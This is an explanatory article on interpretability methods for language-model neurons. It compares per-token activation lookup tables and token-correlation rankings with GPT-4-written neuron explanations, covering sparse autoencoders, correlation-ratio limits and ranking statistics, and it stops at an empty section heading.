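# Explaining neurons by the tokens that activate them, compared with explanations written by a language model

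## Neurons, tokens and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Much of its computation runs through neurons, units whose values are high on some pieces of text and near zero on the rest. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such models, want to know what each neuron responds to and how it affects the model's output. One method is to run a lot of text through the model and record which words activate the neuron. Another is to give such records to a second language model and ask it to describe what the neuron responds to, such as "days of the week".

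A description written by a language model is more pleasant to read than a list of tokens, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presents GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) found that neurons chosen by simple token statistics had far stronger effects on GPT-2 XL's output than neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions, while the descriptions did about as well as a random choice.

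### From token to activation

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, so "warmly" may become "warm" and "ly". In many vocabularies, "school", "School", "schools" and "school" with a space in front of it are four separate tokens.

For each token, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, that researchers call the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how this vector starts with values that depend on the token's identity and is updated at each layer. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) processes the updated vector at each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability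 for every possible next token.

The neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward block. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues write the block's output as a sum over them:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u \, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g\left(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u\right)$$

Here $x$ is the running state that the block receives. Multiplying $x$ by neuron $u$'s input weights, $w^{\text{in}}_u$, gives a single number that is large when the state matches the neuron's pattern. The nonlinear function $g$ is applied to that number (in some models it turns negative values into zero), and the result, $n_u$, is the neuron's activation. The block then multiplies the neuron's output row, $w^{\text{out}}_u$, by the activation and adds the product to the running state. The input weights and output row are fixed after training,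 while the activation changes from token to token.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reprints the prompt OpenAI used to ask GPT-4 for descriptions. The example below comes from that prompt and gives activations on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Token | warm | ly | affecting | and | so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At "affecting" the block adds roughly three times as much of this neuron's output row as it does at "warm", and it adds nothing at the other tokens. The prompt's sample explanation for this neuron is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". That fits the activation of 6 at "affecting" well enough, but it doesn't explain the 2 at "warm". A record of the activations would include the 2, but it would have no value for "touching" until that token appeared in the data, whereas someone with the description could guess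 one.

The same token can also produce different activations in different sentences, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the neuron's input. If a record has only one value per token, that value has to be an average over contexts.

### Neurons that respond to several things

There is a decent theoretical reason to look at individual neurons. Without the function $g$, one could rotate the coordinates of the block's middle layer, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get exactly the same output, so no single coordinate would mean anything in particular. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, it rules out such a rotation. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own than arbitrary directions are.

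Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a list too varied for any short phrase to cover.

The usual remedy is to change the unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector of activations from a few items in a large dictionary. In the notation of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with constant terms left out:

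$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \, d_j$$

In this formula, $x$ is the vector of activations to be rebuilt, each $d_j$ is a learned direction, and each $z_j$ is the strength of that direction at the current token. There are many more directions than numbers in $x$, but almost all the strengths are zero at any one token. Each direction is an SAE feature, and one can describe and test it in the same way as a neuron. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

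*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable. More recent work suggests a narrower gap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) points out that when earlier studies compared features and neurons to trace which parts of a model drive a behaviour, they often treated the feed-forward block's output as the "neurons" instead of the activations inside it. Using the activations cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With a better method of scoring each neuron's contribution as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, with the remaining neurons held at their average values. The paper also notes that SAE reconstructions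 are imperfect and that features can split or absorb one another.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. It compares neurons with the features of transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to imitate a whole feed-forward block. One test measured how well the examples that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the examples came from the full range.

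*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's method shows GPT-4 the five excerpts on which a neuron activates most strongly. GPT-4 therefore bases its description on the excerpts where the neuron's behaviour is most consistent. Averaging the neuron's activation for each token also takes its less consistent behaviour into account.

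### Describing a neuron and finding a concept

People use explanations of neurons for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to predict a particular neuron's activation at each token. The other is to find which neurons represent a particular concept, such as numbers.

To predict a neuron's activity, a description has to be right about where the neuron stays silent as well as where it fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron in an image model that fires only on pets. The test set is two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" covers all three images that fire the neuron, but also the three that don't. "Dog" covers only images that fire the neuron, but misses the cat. Of the three labels, only "pet" gets all six images right, and a test that used only the images that fire the neuron could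 not distinguish "pet" from "animal".

A token lookup table assigns each token the neuron's mean activation on that token, regardless of context. It is a simple alternative to explanations written by a language model, and it contains no verbal description.

Huang and colleagues found that about 13 percent of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons concern numbers, which comes to roughly 40,000 neurons. That list is too long to be much use to someone who wants to change how the model handles numbers, so the neurons have to be ranked. One can rank them by confidence in the written description or by token correlation, which puts first the neurons that fire strongly on the concept's tokens and weakly on other tokens. Descriptions that predict activations well could still rank the neurons badly.

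### Encoded information and used information

Suppose a neuron fires on every past-tense verb and on nothing else. Anyone reading its activation could tell whether a verb was in the past tense, so the neuron encodes tense. But the model may not use the neuron to determine the tense of its next word. Later layers might not use its output, or might get the same information elsewhere.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the information a neuron encodes is not always information the model uses. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in multilingual BERT's representation of a word, not units inside a feed-forward block. They ranked these numbers in three ways for attributes such as tense and gender. Two rankings came from probes, which are classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the representation. The third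 was much simpler and compared each number's average value across the attribute's labels. They then shifted the top-ranked numbers towards a different label and checked whether the predicted word changed to match, for example from "sleeps" to "slept".

The simple ranking usually did better than the probe-based rankings at changing the model's output, though it was usually worse for reading the attribute off a few top-ranked neurons. For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting the 50 neurons it ranked highest gave the same word with a changed gender in 37 percent of predictions. The probe-based rankings levelled off at 29 percent with 50 neurons and 25 percent with 80. The type of intervention also mattered a great deal. When Antverg and Belinkov set those same 50 neurons to zero instead of shifting them, only 1 percent of predictions went wrong, and none in the intended way. A causal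 test that finds no effect may therefore reflect a poorly chosen intervention rather than neurons that the model doesn't use.

A feed-forward neuron can even suppress the tokens that activate it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons in the OPT family of models that fire on just a handful of tokens. One responds to "weather" and its variants. Its output row pushes the model towards "patterns" and "conditions", which are sensible next words, and away from "weather". More than 80 percent of the neurons of this kind suppress the tokens that trigger them. For the neuron in this example, "weather" describes very well when it fires but is a poor guide to the effect of increasing its activation.

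OpenAI acknowledges that its own descriptions cover a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input and leave out its downstream effects. For example, the description "full stops" fits a neuron that fires on full stops whether the neuron is used to predict that a capital letter comes next or to count sentences.

An explanation can be tested in two ways. An observational test checks whether it predicts when the neuron fires, which requires only running the model and recording the neuron's activations. A causal test changes the neuron's value and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In Huang and colleagues' example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and the experimenter takes a neuron thought to represent the year and gives it the value it has when the prompt contains 2000 instead. If the neuron does represent the year, the model should answer 2001.

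### What a written explanation has to beat

Token statistics take little compute to collect. Voita and colleagues recorded neuron activations over more than 5 million tokens, for models of up to 66 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. Written explanations also require recording activations, and then a capable language model to write the descriptions. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's original prompt format used an average of 2,338 tokens per neuron. For all the neurons of GPT-2 XL, that would be about 718 million prompt tokens, not including any used to check the descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, estimated the cost of earlier methods at about 200,000 dollars.

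Descriptions written by a language model can also be ambiguous. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask how a reader should interpret "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. With a lookup table, the reader can check whether "pasta" has a high number next to it.

Written explanations can still be useful. Nobody can quickly read a table with tens of thousands of rows, and a good phrase may extend to tokens that never appeared in the sample, or capture a dependence on context that an average over contexts has to miss. These advantages can be measured. GPT-4 works from lists of tokens and activations, the same kind of data that goes into the table, so the fair measure of its contribution is how much better its description is than the table at predicting the activations or picking out the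 neurons that change the output. A description that scores well against random guessing may still have added nothing to the list of tokens it came from.

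## Predicting a neuron's activation from the current token alone

A token lookup table, which stores one average activation per token, is about the simplest possible model of a neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes OpenAI's 2023 comparison of such tables with GPT-4's explanations. How accurate a table can be depends on how much the current token determines the neuron's activation, which varies greatly between neurons.

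### Building the table

A researcher runs a corpus through the model, records the neuron's activation at every position, groups the positions by token, and averages each group:

$$\hat m(t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i:\,x_i = t} a_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation there, and $n_t$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs. To predict the neuron's activity on new text, the researcher looks up each token's average activation. One pass through the corpus is enough to compute the averages for every neuron in the model, because the program only has to keep a running sum for each pair of neuron and token. But GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 307,200 neurons, so its tables would contain about 15 billion numbers.

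*TopK Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same formula but divides by the number of tokens in the whole corpus instead of by $n_t$. If a neuron fires equally strongly on two tokens and one is twice as common, the common one gets twice the value. This works for the paper's purpose of measuring how a neuron's total activation spreads over the vocabulary, but it would give bad predictions of the activation at any single position.

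Voita and colleagues increased their corpus from 5 million tokens to over 20 million when they looked for neurons that never fire. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. With a vocabulary like GPT-2's, 5 million tokens gives an average of roughly 100 occurrences per item, but word frequencies are so uneven that many items will occur only a handful of times.

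The averages for rare tokens are therefore noisy. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists per-token averages from 100 long documents. These are averages of a count of internal events at each token, not of one neuron's activation, but the statistics work the same way. The token "2" occurs 1,066 times and its average has a standard error of 0.06, while "9" occurs 50 times and has a standard error of 0.44. A small standard error can also be misleading. "Today" occurs exactly 100 times with a standard error of 0.00, probably because it is in the same opening phrase of every document, so its average is weak evidence about "Today" in other contexts.

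Some tokens won't occur in the corpus at all, and the table needs a default for them, such as zero or the neuron's overall mean. A gentler option is to pull every average towards the overall mean $\bar a$, and to pull harder when there is less data:

$$\tilde m(t) = \frac{n_t\,\hat m(t) + k\,\bar a}{n_t + k}$$

With $k = 10$ and an overall mean of 0.1, a token that appeared once with an activation of 8 gets 0.82 instead of 8. After 1,000 occurrences, the correction has little effect. One can also estimate values for missing tokens by running each one through the model alone or in a short template, though that measures the neuron in an unusual context.

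The table has to be tested on different text from the text used to build it. A token that occurs once in the original corpus has an average equal to its only activation, so the table predicts that activation perfectly. Even if activations had nothing to do with tokens, a table built from $N$ positions containing $k$ different tokens would explain, on average, $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance in that corpus. Ten excerpts of 1,024 tokens might contain 2,500 different tokens, which gives a share of 24 percent, or a correlation of about 0.49. With 50,000 different tokens in 5 million positions, the share is 1 percent.

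### The first token in the text

Many models receive a special beginning-of-sequence marker before the text. Voita and colleagues left it out of their search for neurons that detect tokens, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in their GPT-2 models that respond to it. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that, elsewhere in the network, a few tokens, always including the first one of each sample, have activation vectors 10 to 100 times longer than any other token's. These tokens make up fewer than one in a thousand, but they would dominate a sum of squared errors.

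Including the marker can make a useless table look excellent. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 100 on the marker, which appears once every 1,000 tokens, and random activations with a standard deviation of 1 on all other tokens. A table that predicts the marker's activation correctly but has no information about the others would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the neuron if the marker is included, and zero if it is excluded.

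If the text has no start marker, the extreme value occurs on whichever ordinary token comes first. A single extreme value for "The" at the start of a document can distort the average used for every "The". Dropping the first position is safer, both when building the table and when testing it.

### The ceiling for any predictor that sees only the token

With unlimited data, the table would contain the true mean activation for each token, but its predictions would still be wrong wherever the neuron's response to a token depends on context. The size of these errors limits how accurate any predictor that uses only the current token can be.

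Let $a$ be the activation at a random position, $T$ the token there, and $m(T) = E[a \mid T]$ the true mean for that token. Let $f(T)$ be any predictor that sees only the token. Since $f$ is constant across all occurrences of a token, only the token's mean activation affects the covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(a, f(T)) = \text{Cov}(m(T), f(T))$$

A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Dividing by the standard deviations of $a$ and $f$ gives the correlation:

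$$\text{corr}(a, f(T)) = \frac{\text{Cov}(m(T), f(T))}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(a)\,\text{Var}(f(T))}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(m(T))}{\text{Var}(a)}} = \eta$$

Setting $f = m$ turns the inequality into an equality, so the table of true means reaches the ceiling. Rescaling the table, say to run from 0 to 10, doesn't change the correlation. Statisticians call $\eta$ the correlation ratio, and its square is the share of the activation's variance that lies between tokens, with the rest lying within them. A language model computes its activations deterministically, so the variance within a token all comes from the earlier text or the token's position.

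If a neuron fires on "May" when it is the month but not when it is the verb, as in "May I come in?", a method that sees only the current token will predict the same activation for both.

| Token | Occurrences | Activation | Token mean | Prediction from "the month of May" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May (month) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| May (verb) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| the | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall mean is 2. The squared deviations of the activations from this mean add up to 96 (two of 36 and six of 4), and those of the token means add up to 32 (eight of 4). A token table's correlation therefore can't exceed $\eta = \sqrt{32/96} \approx 0.58$, however much data it is built from. The explanation "the month of May" can reach a correlation of 1 if whoever applies it reads the sentence and can tell a month from a verb. The explanation "the word May" is also limited to 0.58, because it contains only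 token-level information.

The value of $\eta$ depends on both the neuron and the text used to measure it. In a corpus of dated letters where "May" is always the month, the same neuron would have an $\eta$ of 1. Excerpts chosen because the neuron fires strongly on them will generally give a different value from random text, so a table and an explanation need to be tested on the same text to be compared.

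Two related measures appear in the literature. Gurnee and colleagues labelled every position with several hundred yes/no tests, such as whether the token contains a digit, and computed how much the neuron's variance falls once the label is known:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(a \mid \text{no}) + \beta\,\sigma^2(a \mid \text{yes})}{\sigma^2(a)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of positions labelled "yes". The expression equals $\eta^2$ for a table with only two entries. In the example, the test "is the token May?" gives one third, which is 0.58 squared. A test that depends only on the current token cannot score above the full table's $\eta^2$, but a test that uses grammar or topic can.

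The other measure is the token entropy in *TopK Language Models*. It takes the share of a neuron's total activation that falls on each token and computes the entropy of those shares, so a low value means most of the activation falls on a few tokens. The "May" neuron has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, because all its activation falls on one token. Its $\eta$ is still only 0.58. A neuron can activate for no other word and still fire on only half of that word's occurrences.

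### Adding the tokens before it

Giving the table more context can improve its predictions. Suppose that in the example "in" comes before both months and a full stop comes before both verbs. A table with an entry for each pair of tokens would store 8 for "in May" and 0 for ". May", and would reach a correlation of 1. If the entries are true means, extra context never lowers the highest correlation the table can reach, because splitting a group of positions into smaller groups cannot reduce the variance between groups.

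With real data there is a price. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and most will never turn up. The entry for "in May" is also no help with "last May". Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, tried to get around this by keeping only the context that matters to a particular neuron. Their method starts from excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly and works through four steps:

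1. It finds the token with the highest activation, discards everything after it, and adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value.
2. It replaces each remaining token with padding and measures how far the activation falls. A large fall marks a token as important.
3. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the important earlier tokens, and the method keeps each new version that still gives at least half the activation.
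4. It merges the results into a graph that starts at the firing token and runs backwards through its context, with wildcards in place of the unimportant tokens.

To predict an activation, a program checks whether the current token is in the graph, then works backward through the earlier tokens, matching them to a path. If it completes a path, it returns the activation stored at the end; otherwise, it returns zero. One graph describes a neuron that fires on "except" when one of several particular words comes before it.

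Foote and colleagues built graphs for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, which took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor. They compared the graphs with two tables. One had an entry for each token and the other had an entry for each token together with the five before it. All three methods learned from ten excerpts per neuron and were tested on ten others. A neuron counted as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. The average F1 scores were:

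| Layer | Neuron to Graph | Token table | Table with five earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The tables fail in opposite ways. In layer 0 the token table has a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.45, because it lists the tokens that can activate the neuron but not when they do. The longer table has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.13, because its predictions are nearly always right for the sequences it covers, but it covers very few.

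These numbers understate how well an ordinary lookup table can work. The token table of Foote and colleagues stores the highest activation seen for each token, not the mean, so if a token strongly activates the neuron once, the table predicts that it always will. Ten excerpts is also very little data. However, the model suited all three methods, because its activation function (SoLU) was designed to make each neuron respond to one thing. The fall in F1 with depth is more dependable, because the conditions were the same in every layer. Foote and colleagues also gradually removed context and found that neurons in later layers needed more of it, on average, to keep firing.

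Some neurons depend only on the previous token. Gurnee and colleagues found one that fires when the previous token contains a comma, whatever the current token is. They reran their token tests with all the labels shifted by one position and found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6. An ordinary token table would predict these neurons badly, but a table for the previous token would predict them very well. Other neurons depend on position in the text rather than on any token, so neither table would predict them.

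### Neurons that detect tokens

The current token alone predicts some neurons' activations well. Gurnee and colleagues searched for "universal" neurons, which fire on the same inputs in models trained from different random starting points. The most common type they found was the unigram neuron, which fires more or less only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Unigram neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron of this kind. Several neurons often respond to the same word but treat its variants differently, for instance by firing when the token starts a word but not when it falls in the middle. A table of each token's activation can capture these differences because each variant has its own entry.

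Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model, about 1 percent, counted as universal. Unigram neurons are the largest family in that group, but this doesn't show that most neurons are unigram neurons.

Voita and colleagues used a stricter definition and applied it to much larger models. They started with neurons in the first half of the network for which one to five tokens cover at least 95 percent of the activations. They then kept only the tokens that activate the neuron at least 95 percent of the time they appear, and accepted the neuron if these tokens still covered at least 95 percent of its activations. For an accepted neuron, the presence of one of its tokens predicts whether it fires with a correlation of roughly 0.95 or better. This result doesn't cover how strongly the neuron fires, because they recorded only whether each neuron was on or off.

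The largest model, OPT-66b, has 5,351 of these token detectors, which is around 0.2 percent of its about 2.4 million neurons. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't.

### Lookup tables inside sparse autoencoders

SAE features also contain a lot of token-level information. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a popular set of GPT-2 small SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They suggest two causes. The model's internal vector at a position is usually similar to the one it produces when it reads the current token alone. Short, common sequences also appear so often in the training data that an SAE lowers its error most by memorising them.

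Their answer was to build the lookup table into the SAE. In the notation used earlier for an SAE, with constant terms left out again, the reconstruction becomes:

$$x \approx L(t) + \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j$$

$L(t)$ is a vector for the current token $t$, so this table stores a vector for each token, whereas the neuron's table stores a single number. $L(t)$ starts as the vector the model produces for the token on its own after the beginning-of-sequence marker, scaled down because the features also contribute, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to encode which token is present and can specialise in representing context.

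On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active features. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the model's own vectors with SAE reconstructions raised its prediction error, but the table cut that increase from 7.6 to 4.5 percent at layer 12 and from 15.5 to 12.1 percent at layer 20. The share of features that fire on any single token shown in isolation fell below 5 percent. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE by hand, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, and the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE. They acknowledge that the sample is small.

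These results don't show that a table can replace the model. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* points out that vectors computed from the last few tokens are close to the real ones in squared error but don't give similar prediction quality. The small part of the vector that depends on context matters a lot for predicting the next word. The results also don't transfer directly to feed-forward neurons. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which starts out as the token's own vector, so it is less surprising that the token's identity remains visible there.

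### Counting single-token features

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* counted how many of 3.5 million SAE features from five models fire on one vocabulary item and its variants. It found that such features concentrate in layer 0 and are much rarer in larger models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 3.9 million features and six models.

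Cho and colleagues look at a feature's 20 strongest activations. A feature passes if the second-highest activation is at most 70 percent of the highest, one word accounts for at least 12 of the 20, and the token is a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 features pass, 331 of them in layer 0. The headline figure of 1.48 percent comes from dividing the 364 features from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 features, it is 0.12 percent.

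Cho and colleagues count 364 features in total, far below the 35 to 45 percent that Dooms and Wilhelm report, though both studies looked at the same family of GPT-2 small SAEs. In layer 8, where Dooms and Wilhelm did much of their work, Cho and colleagues count only one. Differences in definition explain much of the gap. Dropping the complete-word rule alone raises the total to 4,227. The rule about the two highest activations also suits this purpose poorly. It would exclude a feature that always fires at the same strength on one word, because its two highest activations would be equal, yet a token table would predict that feature perfectly. So the low count doesn't show that a table would do badly on the other features.

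The number of single-token features also depends on the SAE. In layer 0, they are about 46 times as common in the GemmaScope SAEs as in the LlamaScope SAEs, for models of similar size. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero LlamaScope count to a conversion step that changes the distribution of activations. When they searched by each feature's direction instead, they found 2,872 single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B.

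Token-level features alone are not evidence that a model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia-6.9b with SAEs trained on versions with random weights. The random models also produced single-token features that were easy to explain, as long as each token kept a consistent starting vector. Only the trained model produced features that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

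### Context in the first layer

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found many neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small for which a token table can't be nearly complete, even though unigram neurons cluster in the first two layers.

Gibson held the current token fixed at "the" and asked what else could move a neuron. Six attention heads in the first layer spread their attention widely over the earlier text, and their combined effect on a neuron is close to a weighted sum in which each earlier token makes a fixed contribution:

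$$\text{effect on neuron } j \approx \sum_i p_i \, c_j(x_i)$$

The weight $p_i$ depends on how far back the token is, and $c_j(x_i)$ is the token's contribution to neuron $j$. Gibson computed the contributions from the model's weights and one sample text, without recording activations over a large corpus. Across the selected neurons, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true effect of the six heads.

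One neuron fires on Commonwealth English and not on American English. "Colour", "whilst" and "NHS" raise its activation, and "color", "gotten" and "GOP" lower it. Other neurons respond to program code, religious texts or astronomy. A token table misses these effects of context because it has only one entry for each token, so its prediction for "the" is the same in a British newspaper as in an American one. The formula is also a kind of lookup table, but it looks up the surrounding tokens instead of the current one.

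It is hard to say how common such neurons are, because Gibson set the threshold to select at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. The tests also measured the contribution of context rather than its share of a neuron's total variance, so some of these neurons may still have a fairly high $\eta$ if the current token also affects them strongly. A table can help find those with a lower $\eta$, since large errors suggest that context matters. OpenAI's researchers compared neurons with token baselines and found some that fire on similes.

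### Deeper layers and larger models

Token tables generally get worse with depth. The token table of Foote and colleagues fell from an F1 of 0.53 in the first layer to 0.27 in the sixth, and both unigram neurons and token detectors occur early in the network. The concentration of single-token SAE features in layer 0 is weaker evidence. In GPT-2 small, 91 percent of these features are in layer 0, but in Gemma-2-2B only 3 percent of those that Cho and colleagues found were there. For Gemma they used the search by direction, which can select at most 1 percent of any layer, so the method causes some of the even spread of features across layers.

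The evidence is mixed on whether the current token predicts activations better in larger models. Larger OPT models have more token detectors, and those with at least 13 billion parameters have many starting from the first layer. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough neurons for some to be dedicated to individual words. Larger models also have more neurons that never fire on the text tested, including over 70 percent of the neurons in some layers of OPT-66b. Predicting zero for every token is exactly right for these neurons on that text, but the correlation between their predicted and actual activations is undefined.

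By Cho and colleagues' measure, single-token SAE features are rarer in larger models, making up 1.48 percent of features in GPT-2 small, 0.47 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B. This is compatible with the trend in OPT models because larger OPT models have more neurons, whereas the SAEs for both Gemma models have 16,384 features per layer, so the same number of features has to cover more in the larger model. In GPT-2 small, widening the SAE from 4 to 32 times the length of the model's internal vector raised the share of single-token features from 0.8 to 1.48 percent.

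## Ranking neurons by how closely they follow a concept's tokens

A token lookup table starts with a neuron and predicts its activations. The second kind of baseline starts with a concept, such as years, and ranks neurons by how closely their activations follow the concept's tokens. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats matching neurons with concepts as choosing a similarity function, such as how well a neuron's activation classifies inputs as containing the concept. The same function can be used to find the best concept in a list for a given neuron or to rank neurons for a given concept.

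### The procedure used on GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues ranked neurons in this way for six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect at least 30 strings that express the concept, such as the names of countries.
2. Put each string into a template that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is".
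3. Run the model on these inputs and record the activation of every neuron in a layer at each token.
4. Rank the neurons, putting first those with high activation on the concept's tokens and low activation on the other tokens.
5. Keep the top K percent. Each layer has 6,400 neurons, so the top 1 percent is 64 neurons.

The ranking had an advantage over GPT-4's explanations in the causal test, because it uses the test inputs themselves.

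The paper describes the fourth step in one sentence, without a formula or a link to code. The name "token-activation correlation" suggests a correlation coefficient, but the description would fit several other statistics equally well. The description also doesn't specify how to treat a string of several tokens. In their observational tests, Huang and colleagues used the highest activation over the string, and they may have done the same here.

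The "other tokens" are only the rest of the template, such as "The", "capital", "of" and "is" in "The capital of Canada is". So a neuron that fires on all proper nouns would look just as specific to countries as one that fires only on countries. Adding ordinary text to the comparison would distinguish the two.

### Four candidate statistics

Suppose every token position has a label, 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of positions labelled 1, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the neuron's mean activation on each group, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation over all positions. The simplest score is the difference of means:

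$$D = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation when one of the variables is a 0/1 label:

$$r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The square root is the same for every neuron on the same text, so ranking by $r$ is the same as ranking by the difference of means divided by the neuron's standard deviation. If the label depends only on the token, $r$ can't exceed the neuron's $\eta$, the highest correlation any predictor can reach using only the token.

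AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the neuron's activation $a_1$ at a random concept token is higher than its activation $a_0$ at a random other token, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a_1 > a_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_1 = a_0)$$

Average precision (AP) comes from lowering a threshold through the neuron's activation values, from highest to lowest. At the $k$-th value, $P_k$ is the share of tokens at or above the threshold that express the concept, and $R_k$ is the share of the concept's tokens found so far:

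$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

These scores can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are years. Neuron A has an activation of 10 on half the years and 0 elsewhere. Neuron B has an activation of 2 on every year and 0 elsewhere. Neuron C has an activation of 2 on every year and 3 on 300 other tokens.

| | A: half the years | B: every year | C: years and other tokens |
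|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Point-biserial correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Average precision | 0.51 | 1 | 0.25 |

Neuron A has the largest difference of means because its activations are large, even though it doesn't activate on half the years. Its AUROC is only 0.75, because half the years rank above every other token and the other half tie with them. Neuron C has a very good AUROC, since only 3 percent of the other tokens rank above a year. But three quarters of the tokens that activate it aren't years, which lowers its average precision.

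The difference of means also depends on each neuron's scale. In a model whose function $g$ turns negative values into zero, you can double a neuron's input weights and halve its output row without changing the model's output. This would double the difference of means and leave the other three scores unchanged.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee an effect in a causal test. Huang and colleagues swap a neuron's value between two inputs that both contain the concept, such as two different years. Neuron B has the same activation on every year, so swapping its value would change nothing. Neuron A's activation does differ between some years. Real neurons are rarely as uniform as B, but distinguishing between instances of the concept doesn't raise a neuron's score on any of these statistics.

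### How the statistics perform in tests

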